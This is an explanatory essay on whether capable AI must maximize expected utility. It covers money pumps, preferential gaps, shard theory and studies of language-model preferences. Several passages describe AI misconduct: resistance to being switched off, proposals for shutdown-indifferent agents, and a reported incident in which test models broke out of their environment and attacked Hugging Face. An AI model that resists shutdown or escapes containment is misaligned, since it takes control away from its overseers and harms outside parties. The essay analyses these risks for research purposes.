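Economists use a version of utility maximization that does rule things out. They work out what people prefer from what they buy, a method called *revealed preference*. Suppose Anna goes shopping on two days with £5 each time:

| | Apple | Banana | Anna buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 1 apple, 2 bananas | £5 | £4 |
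| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 2 apples, 1 banana | £5 | £4 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket for £4 and spent the last pound on another apple. If she always values more of each fruit, Monday's basket must be better for her than Tuesday's. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's must be better than Monday's. No utility function over baskets that increases with the amount of each fruit can fit both purchases.

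The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a list of purchases fits some utility function of this kind exactly when it contains no such contradiction, including longer ones that run through several purchases. We can also measure how much the theory rules out. If Anna had divided her £5 at random each day, and the shop sold fractions of a fruit, she would have contradicted herself one time in nine. On Selten's measure, a consistent shopper would therefore give the theory a score of 1 − 8/9, or 1/9. The score is low because two shopping trips are a weak test. More trips at different prices would be harder to pass by luck.

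If Anna's utility can also depend on the date, the contradiction disappears, since bananas may matter more to her on Mondays and apples on Tuesdays. No two purchases happen at the same time, so the same change would remove any other contradiction, and the score falls to zero.

Anna may have had a real reason to choose differently on the two days, such as a guest on Monday who loves bananas. If she had no such reason, she wasted £2, because she could have bought each basket on the other day and ended up with the same fruit for £8 instead of £10. We can't tell from the purchases alone whether she had a reason.

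The same thing happens with gambles. In the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between £1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of £5 million in the second. If $u$ is their utility for money in millions, these choices require

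$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.11\,u(1) < 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

No utility function satisfies both. But if we count "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a different outcome from plain "nothing", because it comes with regret, the two outcomes can have different utilities and a function can satisfy both.

The philosopher James Dreier discussed this move, which he called fine individuation, in 1996. He warned that it threatens to make the rules of decision theory trivial. If we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, nobody's behaviour can show that her preferences run in a circle, because the banana she turned down yesterday is never quite the same option as the banana she accepts today. His remedy was to ask people which differences they cared about. Another philosopher, John Broome, proposed in 1991 that outcomes should count as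 different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Either remedy restores some content, but Dreier's requires information from outside the choices themselves, and Broome's requires a judgment about what is worth caring about. (Moral philosophers have had a parallel debate about whether every moral theory ranks outcomes.)

Utility over complete histories can fit any behavior, but utility that depends only on a snapshot of the world at one moment is too narrow to describe many people. It may be the same whether Paul received his watch as a gift or stole it, as long as the world looks the same afterward, and plenty of sensible people care about the difference.

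### The coherence argument

People who expect capable AI to maximize expected utility usually rely on a coherence argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that nobody can describe as maximizing expected utility will sometimes do worse by its own preferences than it could have done.
2. A highly capable AI will avoid this. If we could spot such a mistake, the AI could spot it too and correct it.
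3. We will therefore be able to describe a highly capable AI as an expected utility maximizer.
4. Expected utility maximizers pursue goals, gather resources and resist attempts to switch them off.

A common argument for the first step is the *money pump*. Suppose Paul prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for a swap. He starts with an apple. A trader offers him a cherry for his apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny. Paul accepts each trade and ends up with an apple again, but three fewer pennies. The trader can repeat this until Paul runs out of money.

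The example is convincing because we assume that Paul cares about fruit and money. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares it to buying a flight to Paris and then a flight home. The traveller is back where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. Paul might similarly enjoy swapping fruit. Shah's objection to the fourth step generalizes this point. We can describe any behaviour as maximizing a utility function over histories, so fitting that description doesn't by itself make an agent dangerous.

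The best-known theorem behind the argument, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, is that an agent's preferences between lotteries fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. *Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* rules out circular preferences like Paul's. *Independence* requires that if the agent prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery doesn't reverse the preference. The usual Allais choices violate this axiom. *Continuity* rules out infinitely strong preferences.

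Shah reads the theorem as showing that an agent's choices can be described briefly. Someone could list an agent's choices for all 45 pairs of ten outcomes, but if the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. No list could cover the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but the theorem shows that ten numbers can describe the agent's choices among them. The theorem doesn't restrict what the numbers are. They might be high for human happiness or for paperclips, and most worries about AI are about which outcomes get the high numbers.

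### Preferences with gaps

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first step instead. He argued that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems showing that an agent will do worse by its own standards unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book results are, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem also concerns losses, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

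Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference without being indifferent, even if it picks one option when it has to choose. If Anna is offered two envelopes that each contain £10, she is indifferent, and adding a pound to one will make her choose it. If she is offered a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, she may be unable to say which is better, and adding a pound to the egg may not change that. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and it violates completeness.

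No numbers can represent Anna's preferences among the three options. She considers the egg neither better nor worse than the album, and the same goes for the egg with a pound, so both would need the same number as the album. But she prefers the egg with a pound to the egg alone, so they need different numbers.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can be money-pumped too. Anna has the egg and a pound. A trader offers her the album for both, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer what she has. The trader then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she accepts again. She has lost a pound, but her preferences didn't force her to accept either trade, while Paul's forced him to accept all three of his. Anna can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, after trading the egg and the pound for the album, she would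 refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Thornley shows that if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades, the rule never requires her to act against a preference and protects her from every money pump of this kind.

This is a serious problem for the coherence argument. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but he assumed completeness when arguing for the other three. Paul's fruit still shows that circular preferences can be expensive, but not that a capable agent must be able to compare everything.

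Wentworth and David Lorell replied in 2023 that such agents would have a reason to close the gaps. For example, suppose a couple, Anna and Paul, make every decision together, and each can veto a trade. Tomorrow a dealer will offer them one of two swaps, with equal probability. The first is worth £30 to Anna and costs Paul £10, and the reverse is true of the second. Whoever stood to lose £10 would veto the swap. But if they agree tonight to accept either one, each expects to gain ½ × 30 − ½ × 10 = £10. They then behave like a single agent that adds their two valuations together, at least for these swaps.

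The reply works if both parties can foresee the offers and keep the agreement, and if the gains balance well enough for both to want it. An agent that is only ever offered the first swap has no such reason to change. So the reply is a claim about how agents develop under certain conditions, which is weaker than a theorem about every capable agent. Sami Petersen also showed formally in 2023 that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid money pumps without always acting as if it had closed those gaps.

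Thornley has a practical reason to care about gaps in preferences. He has proposed training AI agents to have no preference between being switched off sooner and being switched off later, so that they won't give anything up to influence when it happens. In 2024 he and his colleagues trained simple agents to behave roughly this way in small simulated worlds. If the coherence argument proved that gaps must disappear, the proposal would fail with more capable agents.

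Thornley denies that capable agents must be expected utility maximizers, while Shah says that everything is one. These claims are compatible because they concern utility functions over different things. Anna's protective rule makes her choice depend on what she turned down earlier, so Shah's recipe gives a utility function over histories that she maximizes. But no utility function over eggs, albums and pounds represents her preferences.

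### Yudkowsky's answer to Shah

In the second half of 2026, Yudkowsky argued in a comment on Shah's essay that Shah had missed the point. He said that almost any RL environment that scores later outcomes will give lower scores to strategies that run around in circles, and that natural selection does much the same to animals. An agent could in principle have an infinitely strong preference for histories full of circular trades, but he argued that training would eliminate it.

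Suppose, for example, that a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and the reward shrinks by 10% for each step it takes. Walking straight there takes 10 steps and earns $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. Circling a pillar first adds 4 steps and reduces the reward to about 0.23, so training will discourage the detour. But if the developers reward only reaching the door, regardless of the number of steps, both routes earn 1 and training favors neither.

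Yudkowsky's example was an incident from July. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models hacked the systems surrounding the test, broke out, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Yudkowsky thinks the attack succeeded because the models didn't have the strange preferences over histories that Shah's argument allows.

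One commenter answered Yudkowsky by separating two claims. The first is that an agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously at very high levels of competence. The second is that AI systems will care about outcomes. According to the commenter, Shah's point was only that the argument needs both claims. An agent might care about acting randomly and never planning ahead, and getting better at satisfying that desire wouldn't make it seek power.

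The commenter thought that Yudkowsky had now given a good argument for the second claim, but that he had tended to assume it in his earlier writing. Developers do train models on outcomes, especially in RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct or code works. No theorem about preferences could have established this, because it is a fact about how companies build AI.

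Another commenter objected that the term "coherence arguments" had always covered a broad class, including Yudkowsky's argument about training, so Shah was wrong to say that such arguments don't lead to goal-directed behaviour. The reply was that a prediction about what developers will do is a different kind of argument. The definition matters little here. If the term includes facts about training, coherence arguments can support conclusions about AI, but those conclusions depend on how the AI is trained.

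The two sides also argued about an imaginary classroom where some teenagers play a stock market game with pretend money. They don't care how much they have at the end, but they love making a share price briefly show 69 or 666, so the market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. The critic answered that these pupils will soon run out of money, leaving the trading to others who play consistently. That seems right if the teacher doesn't hand out more money and at least one pupil wants to win, since otherwise nobody would be there to take over.

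An agent that cares about outcomes need not care *only* about outcomes. Refusing to commit murder doesn't make someone much worse at getting rich. Similarly, developers could give a model no reward when it lies along the way, even if its final answer is correct. Whether this teaches the model to be honest or only to avoid getting caught is a hard question about training, and the coherence argument doesn't help answer it.

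*Foom and doom 2: technical alignment is hard* attributes to Yudkowsky the pessimistic view that superintelligent AI will behave as if it cared only about outcomes, unless someone invents a technique to prevent this. It suggests that many of his other beliefs follow from this expectation. A reader disputed this interpretation, and Yudkowsky may never have claimed that all of an AI's preferences would be about future outcomes. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Yudkowsky, calls it "very likely" that superintelligent AI will exhibit goal-oriented behaviour, which is the right way to state a forecast.

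The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that models can work towards an outcome by means their developers never intended. It is weaker evidence that they care only about outcomes, since an agent with a few firm scruples might have done the same if none of them ruled out hacking. Arepo (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that people who use instrumental convergence to explain the attack have defined the idea too vaguely for it to predict much. This is a fair complaint about the broad idea, but someone could have made a precise prediction beforehand, such as "Models trained to pass tests will break out of the test environment if that helps them pass." That prediction would have looked wrong if several generations of models had stayed inside when escape was easy and useful.

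### A pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximizing some utility function, but doesn't think this makes coherence arguments irrelevant. An argument can make some behaviour more probable without ruling anything out. She also points out that Shah's construction describes an agent's outward behaviour, and the agent may still have conflicting preferences internally.

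She illustrates this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is happy to sit and talk. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, so an observer could describe either as maximizing a utility function for standing still. But the second car will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

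Her other example is an assistant program that arranges a gym membership. It first offers to pay $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 for a membership with morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It is now paying $6 for a membership that doesn't allow mornings. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence. But if one mechanism in it favours saving money, another favours better memberships, and their relative strengths are inconsistent across comparisons, then it is failing by its own standards. The program has a reason to change if it can notice the problem, and its builders have a reason to fix it. A rival program that wastes less money may also replace it.

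Grace expects such changes to leave an agent similar to how it started, but less conflicted. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls will probably settle on something like 12. It is unlikely to start wanting one elaborate sequence of trades, even though that would also be coherent. The changed agent wastes less effort working against itself, so it will pursue its goals more effectively. She concludes that the pressure towards coherence is probably also a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, and therefore at least weakly towards danger.

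This is a better argument than the one Shah attacked, partly because it claims less. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, although she notes that computers have quickly done other things that took evolution and culture a very long time. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) also limits the claim to systems that are already goal-directed to some minimal degree, which excludes a twitching motor because it has no conflict to resolve.

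A commenter objected that Grace never properly defines the preferences inside an agent. In a footnote, she suggests that an internal feature might count as a preference if it tends to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances, but this again describes behaviour. The gap is real, though it may not defeat her argument. We could inspect the gym program and find two pieces of code that assign different values to a dollar. Finding such a conflict in a neural network is much harder, and shard theorists, who have a rival account of what values are, might describe it differently.

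### Counting only simple utility functions

Counting only simple utility functions also gives the claim content. Shah himself expected an agent with an explicit utility function inside it to usually pursue goals, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple.

Commenters on Shah's essay added a physical argument. Suppose a robot sees a red or a green light each second and remembers them all. After 300 seconds there are $2^{300}$ possible histories, about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store a separate, arbitrary action for each one. Most of the utility functions that Shah's recipe allows therefore belong to agents that nobody could build.

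The claim that an agent maximizes a utility function can rule out most behavior if the function must be simple. Consider a robot that twitches left or right 100 times, which can produce $2^{100}$ sequences, or about $10^{30}$. Suppose we allow only utility functions that a computer program of at most 20 bits can specify, and require each to have a single best sequence. There are about 2 million such programs, so at most about 2 million sequences can be optimal. The claim that the robot maximizes one of these functions therefore rules out all but about one sequence in $6 \times 10^{23}$. Without the requirement of a single best sequence, the claim would rule out nothing, because a function that gives every sequence the same utility is simple enough to be allowed, and every sequence maximizes it.

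This has two weaknesses. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which any given list of twitches has a one-letter name. The language therefore has to be chosen before the observations are made, like a prior. Second, a simple utility function needn't describe a goal in the ordinary sense. An agent that always picks the option labelled "A" maximizes a very simple function, which gives 1 to picking "A" and 0 to everything else. That function is simple because the agent's policy is simple, and the agent may have no preferences about what happens after it chooses.

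A stricter test would require the function to be about outcomes and to predict what the agent does in new situations. Suppose Paul watches a robot find its charger in several mazes and suggests that it gets utility from reaching the charger quickly. He can then build a new maze and write down the shortest route before switching the robot on. If he blocks that route, his theory also predicts the detour. Shah's function for the old mazes gives no prediction for the new one until the robot has moved. Paul's theory is wrong if the robot keeps driving to the corner where the charger used to be, even though it can see the charger elsewhere.

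## Shard-like values and the utility function

A robot that drives to the corner where its charger used to be, even though the charger is in plain view elsewhere, looks broken if we assume it wants to charge. A shard theorist would be less surprised, because training rewarded the robot for heading to that corner, so that may be what it learned to do. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in September 2022 to explain how people come to have values, and they expect AI systems trained by reinforcement learning to acquire values in a similar way.

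*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains shard theory with an example. When a person sees a friend smile, her brain's reward centre responds, and her brain strengthens and generalizes the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. She ends up with a shard, a learned influence on her decisions that becomes active around friends. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* describes shards in artificial networks the same way, as computations that steer behaviour in certain contexts and grow stronger when they lead to reward.

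Several shards can be active at once, and Pope and Turner compare the way they influence plans to bidding. For example, a child's juice shard makes her more likely to choose plans that lead to juice. Pope and Turner estimated that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is, so the comparison doesn't mean that each shard is a little person. According to LessWrong, some shards in large networks may be sophisticated enough for people to model them as negotiating with each other.

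Pope told AXRP that values also affect which plans come to mind. Someone thinking about how to get a person's mother out of a burning building will imagine firefighters rescuing her, but probably not an explosion that throws her corpse clear, although that would also get her out. A utility function would rank the rescue above the explosion, but it wouldn't show whether he had thought of the explosion.

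### Many terms or many contexts

One response to shard theory is that a set of shards is just a utility function with many terms. Some shard theorists have said something similar. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, argued that a full utility function is far too big for a brain to represent, but that a brain can hold a rough version made of a few shards, each representing one term. Turner was wary of this argument because it starts from a ranking of all possible worlds, which he thought was already too much to assume.

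We can write both pictures in one formula. Let $u_i(x)$ be how much shard $i$ favours outcome $x$, and let $w_i(c)$ be the shard's strength in context $c$. The agent picks the outcome with the highest total:

$$V(x,c) = \sum_i w_i(c)\,u_i(x)$$

If the shards' strengths are the same in every context, they form an ordinary utility function with several terms. The utility maximizer is then a special case of the shard agent, which reverses the usual claim.

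Suppose Anna has a pastry shard, which gives 1 to a pastry and 0 to a salad, and a health shard that does the opposite. The health shard always has strength 2, while the pastry shard has strength 1 at home and 4 outside a bakery. She therefore chooses the salad at home, by 2 to 1, and the pastry outside the bakery, by 4 to 2. No fixed ranking of the two lunches fits both choices. A trader could charge her a penny at home to swap a pastry voucher for a salad voucher, and another penny outside the bakery to swap it back.

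A defender of utility functions can reply that a pastry outside a bakery is a different outcome from a pastry at home. This makes the shard agent a special case of a utility maximizer again, so each framework subsumes the other. But distinguishing outcomes this finely also made Anna's inconsistent fruit shopping look consistent, and it can fit a utility function to any behaviour.

Shard theory could become just as empty if people explained every action by inventing a shard for it. Turner says the theory doesn't allow this, because a shard should become active only in contexts like those in which it was reinforced. His example is experiments in which people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. They had presumably learned to defer to such men, but it would count against the theory if ordinary people became especially deferential around chihuahuas.

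This example doesn't separate the two pictures very well. A utility maximizer might also obey the man in the lab coat, because she believes scientists, unlike chihuahuas, know what they are doing. A better test would change the context without changing what the agent believes about the consequences.

In 2023, Turner and his colleagues studied a simpler case, a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. They found eleven channels, or sets of artificial neurons, that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly control the network's route by editing them. The routes alone might fit a utility function with one term for the cheese and another for the corner. The channels are better evidence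 for shards because they show that the cheese's influence on the route has its own machinery.

### The dog-and-diamond agent

The claim that shards will eventually merge into a utility maximizer is about how an agent develops, so rewriting a formula can't establish it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, asked Turner whether the shards wouldn't work out a utility function as a compromise, or some coalition of them take control.

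Turner mostly agreed. He thought a wide range of shard-based minds would end up as expected utility optimizers, but called this "a somewhat mild statement". He imagined an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. While it works, its dog shard makes it daydream about dogs, so it gets fewer dogs and diamonds than it could.

Suppose the agent has ten hours a day, and an hour of concentrated work earns one diamond. It spends eight hours at work but daydreams for two of them, so it earns six diamonds. It spends the remaining two hours with dogs. If it stopped daydreaming, it could have seven diamonds and three hours with dogs. Turner expects an agent like this to adopt a better way of deciding, given enough time and the ability to modify itself.

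The utility function would then be a tool that the agent made for its own purposes. Turner argued that the agent wouldn't choose a function if it could foresee that the function would lead to absurd results, such as a universe filled half with dog-like squiggles and half with diamond-like ones, because its existing shards would count against that outcome. It also wouldn't spend much effort working out what to do in bizarre situations it never expected to face.

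Dai wasn't reassured and asked why the agent wouldn't adopt an explicit utility function that fully represented both values. This would stop the shards from interfering with each other, even in unforeseen situations, and make it easier to merge with similar agents. He then raised three dangers. The shards might not be very smart and could choose a bad function by mistake. The function might be fine for the AI but not for us, unless the AI's shards matched ours in both content and relative strength. And competition might push shard-based AIs to become more like optimizers before they were ready, or to build riskier and more competitive AIs themselves, much as humans struggle to stop their own AI arms race.

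Dai and Turner therefore largely agreed about where shard-based minds were heading but still disagreed about whether they would be safe. The daydreaming agent shows how this is possible. If it stops daydreaming, it can choose anything from eight diamonds and two hours with dogs to six diamonds and four hours with dogs without leaving either shard worse off than before. Coherence gives the agent a reason to stop wasting time, but it doesn't determine which of these options the agent will choose or give it any reason to care whether the barking keeps a neighbour awake.

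In another discussion, Dai worried that an AI with many values might have to care about humans in exactly the right way. Turner said this could mean two things. One is that the AI's values must be so precise that its favorite of all possible plans is good for us. He thought this was hopeless, unnecessary and unlike how real agents work. The other is that treating us well might depend on many small details of how the AI weighs things. He granted that getting these right might be very hard, but he still expected agents with many influences to be easier to align, because perfecting part of an AI's motivation is easier than perfecting all of it.

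Dai replied that new approaches often look safer than old ones only because they are too vague for anyone to see how they would fail. He asked how the shards would resolve their conflicts, and what would happen if one had learned a distorted version of human values. Turner called these great points. The questions were fair, since anyone who forecasts that shards will merge needs some account of how.

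### Soares on diamonds

Turner had offered something more concrete in October 2022, a plan for training an AI to value diamonds. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized it a week later, objecting that only some of the AI's shards would be about diamonds. This objection didn't require him to deny that the AI would have shards.

Soares argued that a robot trained only around diamonds would never really learn to think. If its developers also put it in situations that require thought, reward would strengthen other influences on its decisions, such as a drive to understand the world or to use memory efficiently. Even the influences related to diamonds might actually favor glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds.

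He thought these differences would matter most once the AI became smart enough to reflect on its own values. Many people who could never kill 100,000 others one by one could still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this conflict might decide to care about distant people as much as nearby ones, or about nearby people as little as distant ones. We can't predict the outcome from which feeling is stronger now. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet stop after thinking it over.

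This is a strong objection to any confident prediction that the diamond shard will win. It is weaker against Turner's hope that partial success might be enough, because Soares was applying a stricter standard. The diamond problem, as his institute originally posed it, is to build an AI that *definitely* optimizes for one simple thing, to test whether we know how to aim a mind at a target. An AI that made plenty of diamonds while spending many resources on other things would fail that test.

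Experiments could test some of the disagreement. Developers could train simple agents with cut diamonds, then offer them a choice between rough diamonds and cut glass. They could repeat the test as the agents became more capable, to see whether the preference for glitter weakened or came to dominate.

### Whether a group acts like one agent

A mind made of shards is a kind of group, and people disagree about when a group acts like a single agent. In a stylized dialogue written by Soares, Wentworth argues that a market doesn't. The dialogue combines a public debate between Wentworth and Yudkowsky with a conversation Soares had with Wentworth the next morning, and Soares put all the replies to Wentworth in his own voice.

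In a market of two people, Anna values a pepper as much as two mushrooms, and Paul values a mushroom as much as two peppers. Together they own ten of each, and a trader offers them one pepper in exchange for one mushroom. Anna accepts if she owns everything, but Paul refuses if he does. The totals are the same in both cases, so no utility function over the totals describes the market.

Soares answered that this was the wrong set of outcomes. A market can have preferences about who owns what, just as Anna's choice of lunch can depend on where she is. Wentworth then argued that even when outcomes include who owns what, a market passes up gains. Suppose one trade takes a pepper from Anna and gives Paul two mushrooms, while another gives Anna three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Paul. Anna vetoes the first trade and Paul vetoes the second, even though the two together would give Anna two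 peppers and leave Paul where he was.

Soares replied that smart people would accept both trades, and then Anna would give Paul a pepper, so that each ended up with one more. If they couldn't compensate each other, they could still agree beforehand to accept whichever trade came up, like the couple who agreed to take either of the dealer's swaps. He conceded that utility functions alone don't determine how to divide the gains. Multiplying all of Anna's utilities by ten changes none of her choices, but it would give her more weight in a simple sum of their utilities. The pair therefore also need some shared idea of what is fair.

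Wentworth accepted much of this but pointed out that it wouldn't lead the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy with each other. Soares agreed that many real systems avoid trading in circles at a loss but still miss certain gains. He added that it was no coincidence that AI, unlike the pancreas, threatens humanity's existence.

Shards that resemble thermostats are more like the pancreas than the smart traders, because they can't foresee offers or keep promises. But the agent that contains them might be able to do both, and it could notice that daydreaming leaves it with fewer diamonds and train itself to stop. Soares's argument therefore applies well only to agents that can inspect and change themselves.

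### A measure of goal-directedness

To compare the two pictures with real behaviour, researchers need a measure that doesn't count everything as a utility maximizer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed scoring an agent by how well a utility function predicts what it does. They assume that an agent chooses better actions more often, with a number $\beta$ for how consistently it does so. For a single decision between $n$ actions, the score is

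$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\big] - \ln\frac{1}{n}$$

where $d$ is the agent's action, $s$ is the situation, and $\pi_\beta$ is the predicted probability. The second term subtracts what random guessing would achieve.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction using a utility function for cheese has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as predictable.

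The mouse would have shards if it always approached cheese in the kitchen and always avoided it in the hall. If it spends half its time in each room, a utility function for cheese alone predicts its moves no better than guessing, and the score falls to 0. A utility function for both cheese and room predicts every move, and the score returns to 0.69. The measure can't determine which function is the right one to use, but it shows that each side has to make an assumption about whether utility can depend on the room.

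MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on which variables the utility function can use. If it can depend on the agent's own actions, every agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score, so they recommend leaving the actions out. For the same reason, they advise against scoring a language model on the text it produces. They also warn that a score may change when the agent enters new situations.

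"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests its method in a small grid world where an agent walks to a goal past a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it off course. The goal-directedness score fell as the agent was made to act more randomly. It also fell when the goal was made larger and easier to reach, because success was then weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. These tests checked whether the measure behaves sensibly, not whether modern AI systems have fixed goals.

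### Language models with a ranking

The best-known evidence for the utility picture in language models comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

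They gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, and fitted these numbers to the choices using

$$P(\text{model picks } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For example, if two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the better one 84% of the time.

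The fit could have failed, because it used only 1,000 numbers to account for 124,750 pairs of outcomes, and the researchers tested it on choices they hadn't used for fitting. The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle like Paul's apples, bananas and cherries, compared with the quarter expected from random preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems had emerged in the models, including some that developers surely didn't intend. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

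These results are strong evidence against the idea that large models answer such questions haphazardly, but only weak evidence against shards, because nearly all the choices came from the same kind of short question. The strengths $w_i(c)$ don't change within a single context, so a shard agent would have a consistent ranking too.

The researchers did vary the context in some checks. The preference rankings of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed very similar across seven languages, and when the questions followed long stretches of software engineering work. This is evidence against the view that models' preferences change whenever the context does. But shard theory expects changes only where training has attached different influences to different contexts, and these checks weren't designed to find those contexts.

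When models had no clear preference, they often picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues treated this as a way of expressing indifference and averaged it out, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices. The improvement supports their interpretation. But because of the averaging, the fitted function describes the models' averaged choices, and something else produces many of the individual answers.

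The trend with model size fits the forecast that agents become more coherent as they become more capable. It isn't evidence that shards bargained, since the researchers compared different models rather than following one model as its conflicts were resolved. More training on human text might produce the same trend without any bargaining.

### Changing the wording

A fixed utility function over outcomes should give the same answer when only the description of the outcomes changes. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) checks this by rewriting questions. For example, a variant of a question about two treatment programmes rewords an option that originally said "100 individuals are saved". Psychologists have long known that this kind of change can affect people's choices.

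*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a vote in which individual and group interests conflict, using two logically equivalent wordings and running each 20 times per model. The models chose option B in 4.3% of runs with the first wording and 68.8% with the second.

A vote is an awkward test of the utility picture, even though this result looks like clear evidence against it. The outcome depends on whether enough voters choose the same option, so the best choice depends on what one expects the others to do. If a model assumes that the other voters see the same wording, it may expect a cooperative description to make them choose B, which could make B a better choice for it too. Its choice could then change because its beliefs changed, even if its utilities stayed the same. The question about treatment programmes is a better test because nobody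 else's choice affects the result.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, used prices, which leave less room for this explanation. They asked six models to judge what a person with certain preferences would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If a model judges that Anna would pay £150 for one flight and £120 for another, it should also judge that a payment of £30 would make her indifferent to swapping them. The models' answers often violated requirements like this, and they differed substantially even from the utility function that fit them best.

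The models in this study were estimating someone else's preferences, so the results aren't direct evidence about their own. A person with perfectly consistent values might be bad at guessing what a stranger would pay for a hotel room. The results are still worrying for anyone building an assistant that fits a utility function to such guesses and acts on it.

### Offering models what they prefer

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether a model's ranking of outcomes affects what it does when nobody is asking it to choose between them. This is the test that bears most directly on the two pictures.

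They first repeated the earlier method with seven models and four groups of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries and adopting different policies. On average, a single ranking predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promise.

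| Difference between the prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no clear difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort improved the work in 25. So the models could have done better, and the judges could tell when they did. The models did worse work for harmful causes, so they also responded to some promised consequences.

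If the ranking were a goal that guided everything the models did, they should have tried harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. This result counts against a single utility function that applies in every context, but only if the models took the promises seriously, and they might have assumed that no sponsor existed. The effect of the harmful causes makes that assumption less likely but doesn't rule it out, because training against helping with harm could affect a model's behavior even when it thinks a scenario is fictional.

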